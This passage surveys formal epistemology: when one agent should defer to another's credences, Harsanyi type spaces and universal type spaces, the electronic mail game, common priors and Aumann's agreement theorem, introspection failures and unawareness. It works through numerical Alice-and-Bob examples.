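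Some philosophers would say that Alice needn't specify a prior at all. According to Evidential Uniqueness, there is only one permissible state of belief for any body of evidence, so if Bob is rational, his total evidence settles his credence. Meacham reports in *Deference and Uniqueness* that recent authors have used principles about deferring to others to argue for this view. He replies that their arguments need a particular kind of deference principle that there are reasons to reject. Even if Evidential Uniqueness is true, Alice would still have to know that Bob is rational.

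The model must also specify how Bob revises his beliefs. A Bob whose prior is 0.3, like Alice's, might ignore that prior once he sees a forecast and go by the forecast's accuracy alone. His credence in rain would then be 0.8 after "wet" and 0.2 after "dry", whereas conditioning would give 0.63 and 0.10. After seeing the forecast, he has the same credences as the Bob who started from 0.5. They differ only on days when they miss it, when their credences are 0.3 and 0.5 respectively.

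Forgetting an observation is another departure from conditioning. If Bob may have forgotten the forecast by one o'clock and returned to a credence of 0.3, Alice can't infer from that credence that he never looked at the forecast.

Bob doesn't need to know his rule. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, points out that people can revise one belief in the light of another without any opinion about how the two are connected, or even about what they believe. The rule is part of Alice's description of Bob. If he lacks the time or computing power to follow any such rule exactly, her description has to be more complicated.

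### When Alice should adopt Bob's credence

With the differing priors, Alice learned something from Bob's credence but didn't adopt it. Often it is reasonable to adopt it. Philosophers say that Alice defers to Bob about X if, for every credence *p* that she thinks Bob might have in X,

P(X given that Bob's credence in X is *p*) = *p*

If Alice and Bob share a prior, and Bob conditions on evidence that forms a partition, Alice defers to him before she has any evidence of her own. The event "Bob's credence is *p*" consists of one or more of his cells. Conditional on each of these cells, the shared prior gives X a probability of *p*, because that is how Bob arrived at *p*. The average over the cells is therefore also *p*. In the three-row table, if Alice learns that Bob's credence is 0.63, 0.30 or 0.10, she should adopt it as her own. Deference also explains why the average of Bob's possible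 credences, weighted by their probabilities in the table, equals Alice's credence of 0.3.

Haim Gaifman built this condition into a 1988 theory of higher-order probability, in which an expert function is a probability function whose values an agent would adopt on learning them. *Deference Done Right* lists highly rational agents, objective chances and one's own future credences among the possible experts.

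Bas van Fraassen had already applied the condition to one's own future credences in 1984, calling it "reflection". For example, your current credence that you passed an exam, given that your credence in an hour will be 0.8, should be 0.8. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) treats Gaifman's and van Fraassen's conditions as principles of the same form.

Reflection is too strong a requirement to place on every rational person. Someone who expects to be drunk at midnight shouldn't now adopt the confidence she will then have in her driving. She also shouldn't defer to a later self who will have forgotten something important. Reflection is much more plausible when she is sure that her beliefs will change only by conditioning on new evidence.

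Demski uses the same equation to define when Alice would adopt Bob's belief, and he calls the relation "endorsement". Van Fraassen said whom a rational person must endorse, whereas Demski wants to study the relation in general. For example, Alice may endorse Bob's beliefs about rain but not about horse racing.

Demski also separates endorsing a belief from actually updating on it, and he would use the word "deference" only for updating. He describes a conditional probability as "sort of like a plan for updating", which people don't always follow. Alice's credence in rain, given that Bob's is 0.63, may be 0.63 today. But when she meets him she will learn much more than his credence, perhaps including that he smells of beer, and she may reasonably end up with a different number. Demski prefers to work with endorsement because Alice can know her present conditional probabilities, at least roughly,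 but may never find out how she would react to news she doesn't receive.

Endorsement can also depend on what Alice has already heard. She might endorse Bob or Carol when she hears only one of them, and still endorse Carol after hearing Bob, but not endorse Bob after hearing Carol. This ordering isn't transitive, so it doesn't always let her rank all her experts. Demski had expected it to be transitive but hadn't checked.

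Suppose a fair coin has landed where Alice can't see it. Bob peeks and names the correct side three times in four, and Carol does so 99 times in 100. Dave doesn't look at the coin, but he says "heads" if Carol is wrong and "tails" if she is right. Alice should follow Carol over Bob. She should also follow Bob over Dave, since Dave's answer gives her no information about the coin unless she knows Carol's. But she shouldn't always follow Carol over Dave, because if Dave says "heads", Carol is wrong and Alice should bet on the opposite side.

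### More evidence or better judgement

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for treating somebody as an expert. A "database expert" has more evidence than you do. An "analyst expert" is better than you at judging what the evidence supports, but may have less of it.

The simple condition for deference suits a database expert who has all of Alice's evidence and more. It can go badly wrong with an analyst. Suppose Bob has studied the local rainfall for years and puts the chance of rain on an ordinary day like this at 0.2. He hasn't seen the forecast. Alice has, and it was "wet". If she adopted his 0.2, she would be throwing the forecast away. She should instead ask what Bob would think if he knew about it. Starting from 0.2, "wet" would take him to 0.5, and that is the credence she should adopt. In general, if E is everything Alice knows that may be relevant, the condition for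 an analyst is

P(X given E, and given that Bob's credence in X given E is *p*) = *p*

The advice that Alice move to 0.63 rather than 0.8 when Bob had started from 0.5 therefore assumed that she was using him only as a source of evidence about the forecast. If she thought he had better grounds for his prior of 0.5 than she had for her 0.3, she would also be treating him as an analyst, and she should then adopt his 0.8.

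### One person under two descriptions

The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues that Alice's deference to a person depends on how Alice refers to them. In an example from Mahtani's *Précis of The Objects of Credence* (2024), Tom is confident that George Orwell is a writer but not that Eric Blair is, because he doesn't know that they are the same man. Bovens adds that one might defer to Orwell on literary questions without deferring to Blair.

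Tom is missing a fact about who is who. The trouble is harder to see in another of Mahtani's examples, a card game called The Mug. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (Bovens 2024) describes a version with Alice, Bob, Carol and a dealer. The dealer secretly picks one of the three players at random to be "the mug" and another to be "the lucky player". The mug gets a joker and the lucky player gets an ace. The dealer tosses a fair coin for the remaining player, who gets a joker on heads and an ace on tails. Everyone knows these rules, but the players don't know who has which role.

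Before anyone looks at a card, the probability that the dealer has dealt two aces is 1/2, because it depends only on the coin. Then each player looks. Bob has an ace with probability 2/3 if there are two aces and 1/3 if there is only one, so his credence in two aces rises to 2/3 if he finds an ace and falls to 1/3 if he finds a joker.

Suppose Alice hasn't yet looked at her own card. If she learns that Bob's credence is 1/3, she can infer that he has a joker, and she should defer to him by changing her own credence to 1/3.

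Alice should not defer to the mug, even though the mug shares her prior, knows everything she knows, and has also seen a card. The mug is certain to see a joker and so to have a credence of 1/3, and Alice knows this in advance. Deferring to the mug would therefore require her credence to be 1/3 already. By the same reasoning, deferring to the lucky player would require it to be 2/3. She can't do both, and she has no reason to move from 1/2.

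Suppose that Bob is in fact the mug. "Bob's credence is 1/3" and "the mug's credence is 1/3" then describe the same person's state of mind, but Alice should have a credence of 1/3 after learning the first and 1/2 after learning the second. In her model, Bob's credence is 1/3 in the outcomes where he has a joker and 2/3 in the others. The mug's credence is 1/3 in every outcome, because whoever is the mug has a joker, so conditioning on it excludes no outcomes.

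The proof that shared priors lead to deference assumes that the things the other agent might have learned divide the outcomes into separate cells. This holds for Bob but not for the mug, which may have learned that Bob has a joker or that Carol has one. Both can be true at once, so the proof doesn't apply to the mug.

Mahtani's remedy is that Alice should defer to an expert only under an "appropriate" description. In *Replies to commentators*, Mahtani (2024) counts a description as appropriate only if the agent wouldn't change her credence in the proposition at issue on learning that the description applied to her. "The mug" fails because the mug doesn't know that she is the mug, and if she found out, she would realise that her joker had been inevitable and return to a credence of 1/2. "Bob" passes, since Bob already knows his own name.

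Descriptions of times can cause the same trouble. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. Many philosophers, Mahtani among them, think that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. On Sunday she can predict this, but she should still give heads a probability of 1/2. On Mahtani's account, Beauty on Sunday shouldn't defer to "myself on Monday", because on Monday she won't know what day it is. If she learned that it was Monday, she would return to 1/2. This puzzle doesn't arise for philosophers who think she should stay at 1/2 when she wakes.

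### Replies to Mahtani

Bovens thinks simpler repairs are enough. For the card game, he proposes that someone who respects several agents should adopt the average of their credences. The mug's 1/3 and the lucky player's 2/3 average to 1/2, which is the right answer. Mahtani replies by changing the game slightly, so that Alice suspects that seeing an ace sometimes makes people giddy and less rational. Alice now fully respects only the mug, so under Bovens's rule she adopts the mug's credence of 1/3 instead of 1/2. This seems to refute the rule as he states it. Averaging worked in the original game only because the errors about the mug and the lucky player cancelled out.

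Bovens argues that Sleeping Beauty loses information overnight. She knows where she is in the sequence of days on Sunday but not on Monday, so she needn't trust her Monday self. Mahtani imagines a Beauty who arrives at the laboratory without knowing whether it is Saturday or Sunday. She has no knowledge of the day to lose, but the puzzle remains. Bovens could respond that she still knows the experiment hasn't started, and that this is what counts. But then he would need a way to tell which information about the day matters, and Mahtani's test for an appropriate description provides one.

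A different worry is that Tom's beliefs about Orwell and Blair break the rules of probability. If they are the same man, "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" appear to describe one event, and an event can't have two probabilities. In *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, List proposes a coherent way to model such credences. He builds the possible states from sets of sentences that the agent can't show to be inconsistent. Tom can't rule out a state in which Orwell is a writer and Blair isn't, so the two sentences describe different events in the model.

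Mahtani welcomes this as the sort of framework she was aiming at, but notes that someone still has to decide which sets of sentences to allow. If that depends only on the agent's whims, it is unclear what rationality would still require. For the card game, at least, Alice can use a much more ordinary model, in which each outcome records who has which role as well as who has which card.

Mahtani extends her argument to the Principal Principle, which tells people to defer to objective chances. In *The Principal Principle and the contingent a priori*, Bradley defends Mahtani's revised version of the principle against a charge that it is trivial, but denies that the problem of descriptions threatens the role of chance in guiding credence.

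### Trusting an expert without copying them

An expert may not know that he is the expert. Dorst and colleagues call such experts modest and show that nobody can defer to a modest expert on every question.

Suppose Alice wants to follow whichever of Bob and Carol is the better forecaster, but she doesn't know which one is. Bob is 80% sure that he is. Conditional on Bob being the better forecaster, Alice has to be certain that he is. But if she adopted all of Bob's credences under that condition, she would be only 80% sure of it.

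New Reflection, a popular repair, uses the same idea as Hall's condition for analysts. When Alice supposes that Bob is the expert, her supposition includes something he doesn't know, so she should adopt the credences he would have if he learned it.

New Reflection removes the contradiction, but Dorst and colleagues object that it allows you to treat someone as an expert whom nobody should trust. In their example, you give 0.5 to each of the only two possibilities, *a* and *b*, while the supposed expert gives only 0.2 to whichever is actual. If he learned what his own credences were, he could work out which possibility was actual, and so could you if you learned them, so your credences satisfy New Reflection. But you know that he would always bet on the wrong possibility.

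They propose to define deference by decisions instead. You defer to an expert if you would rather have any decision made with his credences than with your own, assuming that he cares about the same things. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting his estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure of accuracy. It is also equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. *Local Trust*, an essay based on their paper, states it as follows: for every quantity X and every threshold *t*,

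your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, is at least *t*

If you learn that the expert's estimate is high, yours must be high too, but it needn't equal his. An expert who gave 0.9 to *a* when *a* was actual, and 0.8 to *b* when *b* was actual, would meet this condition. He is modest, because he is never quite sure which possibility is actual and so can't be sure which credences are the expert's. Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in each possibility would still do well to let him place their bets.

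Most expertise covers only some questions. You might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about share prices. For a single question like this, *Local Trust* adds the matching condition for estimates that are at most *t*. It also shows that you can then trust an expert without satisfying reflection, even if she has no doubts about herself. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.5, and the forecaster's will be either 0.6 or 0.4. You know that it always rains when she gives 0.6 and never when she gives 0.4. You would gladly let her bet for you, but she is badly underconfident, so on learning that her credence is 0.6 you should raise yours to 1.

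*Local Trust* also describes a forecaster who is sometimes overconfident. When you learn that her credence is exactly 0.75, yours becomes 0.70. You would still rather use her credence than the 0.4 you started with, but learning her credence and then using your own revised one is better still. If you copied her credence, as reflection requires, your own information would add nothing.

The Bob who starts from 0.5 doesn't quite earn this kind of trust from Alice. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains and costs 50p. Alice's credence is 0.3, so on her own she wouldn't buy it. If she lets Bob decide, he buys it only after a "wet" forecast, when she thinks it is worth 63p, so she expects to gain 5p a day on average. But if the ticket costs 70p, Bob will still buy it after "wet", because he thinks it is worth 80p, and Alice expects to lose nearly 3p a day. She should let him decide about tickets that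 cost less than 63p, but not about those between 63p and 80p. If she can learn his credence before buying, she can make these decisions herself and avoid the loss.

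## Beliefs about beliefs and the infinite regress

So far Alice has had beliefs about Bob, but Bob may also have beliefs about Alice. Suppose they would like to meet in the park if it stays dry, and neither wants to wait there alone. Whether Bob goes depends partly on whether he expects Alice to go. Her decision depends on her credence in rain and on whether she expects him to go. To predict Bob, Alice has to model his model of her, which includes his model of her model of him, and so on.

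Modelling beliefs about beliefs looks circular. Alice can condition on Bob's credences only if the outcomes in her model include them. If Bob has credences about Alice's credences, the outcomes have to include hers as well. But her credences are probabilities of outcomes, so every outcome would seem to need a list of probabilities for all the outcomes, including itself.

Milch and Koller avoided the infinite regress by calculating beliefs of every order from a shared prior and a list of what each agent had observed. The economist John Harsanyi had published a more general solution, which doesn't require a shared prior, in three articles in 1967 and 1968.

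### Hierarchies and types

Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, distinguish an explicit and an implicit way to describe such beliefs. The explicit way is to write them out order by order. Alice's first-order belief gives probabilities to the states of nature, here rain and no rain. Her second-order belief gives probabilities to combinations of a state of nature and a first-order belief of Bob's. Her third-order belief also covers Bob's second-order beliefs, and so on. This infinite list is her belief hierarchy. It is coherent if the orders agree with each other. For example, if her second-order belief gives the combinations with rain a total probability of 0.63, her first-order belief must also give rain a probability of 0.63. She must also be certain of her own beliefs, and certain that everyone's hierarchy is coherent.

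A hierarchy is awkward to use. It contains infinitely many probability distributions, each over a different set of possibilities, so Alice can't simply take one distribution and calculate what she expects to gain from going to the park.

Harsanyi's implicit approach gives each agent a set of types. A type is a label, such as "Bob after a 'wet' forecast", with a single probability distribution over the states of nature and the other agent's types. This removes the circularity because an outcome now contains only a state of nature and a label for each agent. A separate table lists the distribution for each label.

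For two agents and a set S of states of nature, a type space consists of:

- a set of types for Alice, T_A, and one for Bob, T_B, each with its own collection of measurable sets
- a map m_A, which takes each of Alice's types to a probability distribution over S × T_B, the combinations of a state of nature and a type of Bob's
- a map m_B, which takes each of Bob's types to a probability distribution over S × T_A.

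Both maps must be measurable. For m_A, this means that for every measurable set E of combinations and every number *p*, the types of Alice that give E a probability of at least *p* form a measurable set. Otherwise, Bob could not assign a probability to the claim that Alice gives E a probability of at least *p*. The condition always holds when there are finitely many types and every set of them is measurable.

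In this version, Alice's type includes no credences about itself. Heifetz and Samet instead extend the distribution to cover her own type and require her to be certain of it. They regard the choice between the two versions as a matter of notation.

### A type space with two types each

Suppose Alice and Bob read different forecasts. Each forecast is right four times in five, as in the earlier example, and their errors are independent given the weather. Both agents start from Alice's prior of 0.3. Each has two types, one for each forecast they might read, and both take all this for granted. The probability of rain with two "wet" forecasts is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

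| Alice's forecast | Bob's forecast | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wet" | "wet" | 0.192 | 0.028 | 0.220 |
| "wet" | "dry" | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.160 |
| "dry" | "wet" | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.160 |
| "dry" | "dry" | 0.012 | 0.448 | 0.460 |

Dividing the first two rows by their total, 0.38, gives Alice's beliefs after "wet". They form one distribution over four combinations of weather and Bob's type, and her whole hierarchy of beliefs follows from it.

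Her first-order belief in rain is (0.192 + 0.048) / 0.38 = 0.63, as before.

Her second-order belief is a probability distribution over Bob's possible first-order beliefs. By the same calculation, his credence in rain is 0.63 after "wet" and 0.10 after "dry". She gives the first credence a probability of 0.220 / 0.38 = 0.58 and the second 0.42. If she had seen "dry" herself, she would have given them 0.26 and 0.74.

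Bob's second-order beliefs mirror hers. After "wet" he gives 0.58 to Alice's credence being 0.63, and after "dry" he gives it only 0.26. So Alice's third-order belief, after "wet", is that with probability 0.58 Bob gives 0.58 to her credence being 0.63, and with probability 0.42 he gives it 0.26. On average she expects him to give it

0.58 × 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.26 = 0.44

although she is certain of it herself. One could continue to the fourth order or the four hundredth, and every step would use only these four rows.

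This small space also leaves out many possible Bobs, such as one who missed the forecast or one who suspects that Alice has confused the icons in her app. If Alice uses this space, she assumes that nobody has such beliefs, and that nobody thinks anyone else might have them. Meier (2006) explains in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces* that this can be a problem when an agent does something unexpected. The others then need a type that would explain the behaviour, and a small space may not contain one.

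### A space that contains every type

To be sure of leaving nothing out, Alice would need a universal type space. A type space is universal if every other type space with the same agents and states of nature maps into it in exactly one way that preserves what each type believes.

Mertens and Zamir proved in 1985 that a universal type space exists if the set of states of nature is compact and all the maps are continuous. Compactness is a topological condition, meaning that it depends on which points are close to each other. Roughly, a compact set has no missing points and doesn't extend to infinity. Under these assumptions, the universal space consists of all the coherent hierarchies, so the explicit and implicit descriptions are equivalent.

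Brandenburger and Dekel (1993) reached the same conclusion for any complete separable metric space. One example is the set of possible rainfall amounts, which isn't compact if there is no upper limit. If the only possibilities are rain and no rain, even Mertens and Zamir's stricter assumption of compactness holds trivially.

These proofs have to combine an infinite list of distributions into one distribution over everything on the list. This distribution must be countably additive, meaning that Kolmogorov's addition rule also holds for infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. Therefore, if every event in a shrinking sequence has probability 1, the probability that they all occur is also 1. Kolmogorov's extension theorem provides the single distribution, but it requires some topological assumption.

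Heifetz and Samet showed in 1998 that a universal type space exists even without topological assumptions. They collected the hierarchies of every type in every type space, rather than trying to turn every coherent hierarchy into a type. Each hierarchy they collected came from a type that already had a countably additive distribution, so they could use that distribution for the hierarchy.

In *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) constructed a coherent hierarchy of beliefs that no type in any type space can have, which is a good reason not to start from coherence.

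Their construction starts from a sequence of sets of numbers between 0 and 1, each contained in the one before it. No number belongs to all the sets, yet each set is so scattered that any measurable set covering it has length 1. Suppose somebody picks one number from each set, and Alice is certain that the first *n* numbers are equal. This is possible for any finite *n*, because she can spread her credence over the *n*th set, whose members all belong to the earlier sets. Her belief about the first three numbers also agrees with her belief about the first two, and so on.

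But no single distribution fits all these beliefs. It would have to give probability 1 to the first *n* numbers being equal for every *n*, and so to all the numbers being equal. The numbers can't all be equal, because the shared number would then belong to every set, and no number does. In a compact space, a shrinking sequence of nonempty closed sets always has a point in common, and Mertens and Zamir's proof relies on this to rule out such cases.

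Heifetz and Samet then turn the sequence into beliefs about beliefs. The first item is the state of nature, the second is the state that Bob is certain of, the third is the state that Bob is certain Alice is certain of, and so on.

### Pintér's contrary claim

In *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, Pintér (2012) claims to prove the opposite, also without topology. He replaces the compactness assumption with a condition on how closely measurable sets can approximate other sets, and argues that every measurable hierarchy satisfies it. The intuition is that agents learn nothing new about the world by working through their own hierarchies, whereas he says they can in the counterexample.

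Pintér denies that his theorem contradicts Heifetz and Samet's counterexample, because he thinks the example isn't a measurable hierarchy. In his simplified version of it, the set of pairs of equal numbers isn't measurable, so a second-order belief can't give it a probability. He also alleges a flaw in the original version. Heifetz and Samet rearrange the factors of an infinite product, and he points out that the order of the factors affects which pairs count as equal.

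Neither objection seems decisive. Heifetz and Samet saw that they couldn't use a different set of numbers at each order, because the states of nature determine what the beliefs of every order are about. So they made each state of nature a sequence containing one number from each set, which let every order use the same states. Pintér's simplified version omits this step. Rearranging the factors is also harmless if one keeps track of them. Guarino (2022), in *Topology-Free Type Structures with Conditioning Events*, still treats as established that some coherent hierarchies are not types.

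### When no space is large enough

Meier drops countable additivity and requires only that probabilities add up for finitely many events, because Savage's axioms for rational preference don't imply anything stronger. Whether a universal space exists then depends on which sets the model treats as events. Meier proves that one exists if the model fixes in advance how large an infinite collection of events agents can combine into a new event. He also proves that none exists if every subset has to be measurable and there are at least two agents and two states of nature.

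The hierarchy no longer stops after the first infinity of orders. Two types can agree on all the finite orders and still differ about an event that combines infinitely many of them. If one adds a level for such events, some types differ only at a still higher level. Meier shows that this continues however many levels are added, so any proposed universal space would leave out some distinctions.

Knowledge can cause similar trouble. Alice may know that Bob owns a finite number of umbrellas without knowing, for any particular number, that he owns at most that many. Her credence that he owns at most *n* must still approach 1 as *n* grows. Heifetz and Samet's proof needs this kind of convergence, which knowledge can lack. In other work, they showed that no universal space for knowledge exists in a purely set-theoretic setting. Fukuda (2025), in *The Hierarchical construction of a universal qualitative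 belief space*, nevertheless constructs a universal space for non-probabilistic beliefs, including knowledge, from the hierarchies that such belief spaces can induce.

A type space is complete if every possible belief about nature and the other agents' types belongs to some type. Guarino reports a 2003 result by Brandenburger that no such space exists when a belief is a set of possibilities that the agent hasn't excluded. Suppose it either rains or doesn't, and Bob has two types. Alice faces four combinations, which form 15 nonempty sets, so she needs 15 types. Bob then faces 30 combinations and needs over a billion types. Making the sets of types infinite doesn't help, because a set always has more subsets than members. Probabilistic beliefs can avoid this problem, because a well-behaved infinite space has no more countably additive distributions than points.

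Brandenburger and Keisler (2006) found a paradox of the same kind. Call the strongest thing that Bob believes his assumption, so that everything else he believes follows from it. Then consider this description:

Alice believes that Bob assumes that Alice believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Alice believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. This leads to a contradiction whether or not she does believe his assumption is wrong. If she does, then what she thinks Bob assumes is true, and since she knows her own beliefs, she must think he is right. If she doesn't, then what she thinks Bob assumes is false, and since she knows this too, she does believe his assumption is wrong.

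So no type of Alice can fit the description, though it is easy to write down. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that if the agents can think about everything first-order logic can express about their own model, the model must lack a type for at least one of those thoughts. Heifetz and Samet's agents have a more limited language. They can think about nature, about who assigns probability at least *p* to what, and about combinations of these, but their language has no expression for "the strongest thing Bob believes".

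Measurability can affect which actions count as reasonable. Game theorists call a strategy rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion of every strategy that isn't a best response to any belief about the strategies that remain. In finite games, these are exactly the strategies an agent might choose if everyone is rational, everyone believes this, and so on. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) studies infinite games. Finding a type that justifies a surviving strategy requires choosing a supporting belief for each surviving strategy so that the choices form a measurable map. Zoble proves that if the continuum hypothesis is true, some game has a rationalizable strategy that no type justifies. Under a different set-theoretic assumption, incompatible with the usual axiom of choice, every rationalizable strategy has a type that justifies it. The problem doesn't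 arise for bounded, continuous payoffs on complete separable metric spaces, which cover most applications.

### How many orders matter

If Alice only wants to predict whether Bob will take an umbrella, his beliefs about her may be irrelevant. They matter more when each agent's best action depends on what the other does. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game is the standard example of how much they can matter.

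Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet in the park on a dry day and at the cinema on a rainy one. Each gets 1 if they meet in the right place and 0 if they meet in the wrong one. If they go to different places, the one at the cinema loses 2 and the one in the park gets 0. Alice can see the weather, but Bob works in a room without windows. The probability of rain is 0.3.

If it rains, Alice's phone automatically sends Bob a message. His phone confirms it, her phone confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1% chance of going missing, so on a rainy day the phones send about a hundred messages on average. Alice and Bob can each see how many messages their own phone has sent.

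Suppose Alice goes to the park on dry days. If Bob hears nothing, either it is dry (probability 0.7) or it is raining and the first message went missing (probability 0.003), so he should go to the park.

Now suppose it rains and Alice's phone sends one message but gets no reply. Either her message went missing or Bob's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, because his phone sends a confirmation only if her message arrives:

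0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.503

In that case Bob has heard nothing and is in the park. Alice therefore expects at most 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2 = −0.51 from going to the cinema, so she should go to the park even though she can see the rain.

Bob can now reason the same way if he has received one message and has had no reply to his confirmation. The confirmation probably went missing, in which case Alice is in the park, so he should go there too. The argument repeats for every number of messages. After a hundred messages they both know that it is raining, both know that they both know, and so on for many orders, yet they both go to the park and get wet. If the rain were common knowledge, so that these statements held at every order, they could meet at the cinema.

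Most people would probably go to the cinema after a few messages. The argument requires one more step of reasoning for each message, and people may not think that far, or may not expect others to. Heifetz and Kets (2012), in *All Types Naive and Canny*, report that Strzalecki found several equilibria in the electronic mail game when the players reason only to a finite depth. For example, if the players stop after ten steps, their reasoning needn't rule out going to the cinema after thirty messages.

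Heifetz and Kets construct a universal space that contains limited and unlimited reasoners. A type of depth zero has no beliefs, and a type of any other finite depth has beliefs only about types of lower depth. Types of infinite depth can have beliefs about all the others. Mertens and Zamir's space is the part in which everyone reasons without limit, everyone believes this, and so on.

Alice may therefore reason without limit herself but suspect that Bob doesn't. Heifetz and Kets study the effect of such suspicions in global games, where players receive slightly inaccurate private information about the payoffs. Classical theory leaves only one reasonable action in these games, but both actions become reasonable again if the players merely think that others think, and so on, that somebody might reason to a finite depth. In *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté* (2013), they raise the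 same difficulty for Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem that almost every type has a single reasonable action in a wide class of games. The theorem assumes that players commonly believe in one another's unlimited reasoning.

Alice can't safely cut the hierarchy of beliefs off at the third order and treat the rest as a small correction. She has to specify how far Bob reasons and how far he thinks she reasons, just as she has to specify his prior. Experiments on games give some evidence about how far people typically reason, but whether behaviour can distinguish one type from another is a separate question.

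### The dispute over a common prior

The small type space above came from one table of probabilities, but the definition doesn't require this. Alice could write down any distribution for each of Bob's types and each of her own. A common prior exists only if all these distributions could have come from conditioning a single distribution.

Harsanyi argued for assuming a common prior, and Aumann made this assumption central to his work. On this view, much as in Evidential Uniqueness, two rational people with different credences must have different information.

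One consequence is Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976. If two agents share a prior and their credences in some event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's credence in rain is *p* and Bob's is *q*. Let C be the set of states compatible with everything they commonly know. C consists of whole cells of Alice's information partition, and the shared prior gives rain a probability of *p* conditional on each of these cells. Averaging over the cells, as in the argument for deference, gives rain a probability of *p* given C. C also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, so by the same reasoning the probability of rain given C is *q*, and therefore *p* = *q*.

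In the example, suppose Alice has seen "wet" and Bob has seen "dry", and they tell each other their credences of 0.63 and 0.10. Each can now work out which forecast the other saw, so only the second row of the table remains. Both move to 0.048 / 0.160 = 0.3, which is their shared prior, because the two forecasts cancel out.

If Bob's prior is 0.5, as in an earlier version of the example, he starts the conversation at 0.2 and ends it at 0.5, while Alice ends at 0.3. They can still disagree after sharing all their evidence and understanding each other perfectly.

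Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that a common prior often doesn't describe beliefs anyone actually held. In a type space, the prior is supposed to be what the agents believed before they learned their types. But a type includes all of a person's beliefs, and there was usually no earlier time when Alice didn't know her type. She has only her present hierarchy of beliefs, and it is hard to say why her hypothetical beliefs at an imaginary earlier time should agree with Bob's.

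Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that nothing in the usual account of rationality requires common priors. Savage's axioms require each person's preferences to be consistent, but let people differ in their priors as they do in their tastes. Economists often assume a common prior because without one they could explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable priors. Morris replied that models with different priors can still make definite predictions, and that some disagreements, such as those over a new technology, don't seem to come from differences in information.

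During the 1990s, several researchers independently proved that a finite type space has a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is always common knowledge that every agent expects to gain. This partly answers Gul, because it defines the common prior assumption in terms of present beliefs, without an imaginary earlier time.

For example, suppose Bob's prior is 0.5 again and everyone has seen the same forecast. After "wet", Alice values a £1 ticket on rain at 63p and Bob values it at 80p, so both expect to gain if she sells him one for 70p. After "dry", Alice values it at 10p and Bob at 20p, so both expect to gain if she sells at 15p. Neither has any reason to change their mind on learning that the other wants to trade, so they have no common prior.

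The equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many states. Even where it holds, it explains what a common prior means but gives little reason to believe that people have one. A common prior makes Alice's model much simpler, but if she assumes one for convenience, she can't treat Bob's disagreement as evidence that he has seen something she hasn't.

### Agents who don't know their own beliefs

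The agreement theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know their own credences. Harvey Lederman questions this assumption in *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*. He calls an agent "introspectively omniscient" if, whenever she gives an event probability *p*, she is certain that she does. Most people don't know the exact odds at which they would bet on an election, and finding out could take more effort than it is worth, so it may be rational for them to remain unsure.

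Two weaker assumptions are more familiar. Positive introspection means that if you are certain of something, you are certain that you are certain of it. Negative introspection means that if you aren't certain of something, you are certain that you aren't. Lederman gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether he is completely or only almost certain that there was a banking crisis in 2008. If he is completely certain, positive introspection fails, and if he isn't, negative introspection fails.

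Without these assumptions, people with a common prior can agree to disagree. One of Lederman's examples contains three equally likely states that show how. Suppose a shower will come in the morning, at midday or in the afternoon, and Bob has no further information. His credence in midday is 1/3. Alice's information is as follows:

- If the shower will come in the morning or at midday, she rules out the afternoon.
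- If it will come in the afternoon, she rules out the morning.

In every case two possibilities remain, one of which is midday, so her credence in midday is 1/2. Both credences are common knowledge and come from the same prior, but they differ.

If the shower will come in the afternoon, a perfectly introspective Alice wouldn't stay at 1/2. She would notice that she hadn't ruled out the afternoon, remember that she would have ruled it out if the shower were coming at midday, and conclude that it must be coming in the afternoon. The Alice in this example doesn't make that inference because she isn't sure what she has ruled out. Her possibilities overlap instead of forming a partition, so the averaging step in Aumann's proof fails.

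The same kind of failure can make decisions that look sensible in every state turn out badly overall. In another of Lederman's examples, also with three equally likely states, player *b* chooses between "left" and "right". Given what her opponent does, "left" gives her payoffs of 0, 3 and 0 in the three states, and "right" gives her 2, 0 and 2. In the first and third states, the only other state she can't rule out is the second, so she expects 1.5 from "left" and 1 from "right". In the second state she knows which state she is in, and "left" is again better. She therefore always chooses "left" and averages 1, although always choosing "right" would average 4/3. The second state influences her choice in all three states but occurs only a third of the time.

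Lederman proves an agreement theorem under a condition that is weaker than full introspection and limits how an agent's sets of possibilities can overlap. The existence of a universal type space depends much less on introspection. Heifetz and Samet note that dropping the requirement that each type be certain of itself would change only a few lines of their paper.

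## Agents whose concepts or reasoning do not fit the model

So far, Bob has nearly always had credences about the outcomes in Alice's model, and he has usually worked out everything that followed from what he had seen. But real people have concepts that others lack, and they leave calculations unfinished. Bob may also be as complicated as Alice, in which case a complete description of him may not fit inside her model.

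### Unawareness

Alice adds hail to her outcomes. Bob grew up where it never hails and has never heard of hail, so he has no credence in it at all. A credence of 0 would mean he had considered hail and ruled it out. Economists call Bob's condition unawareness, and it matters to them because people can't write contracts about things they haven't thought of. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of an economist who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might rule out his driveway.

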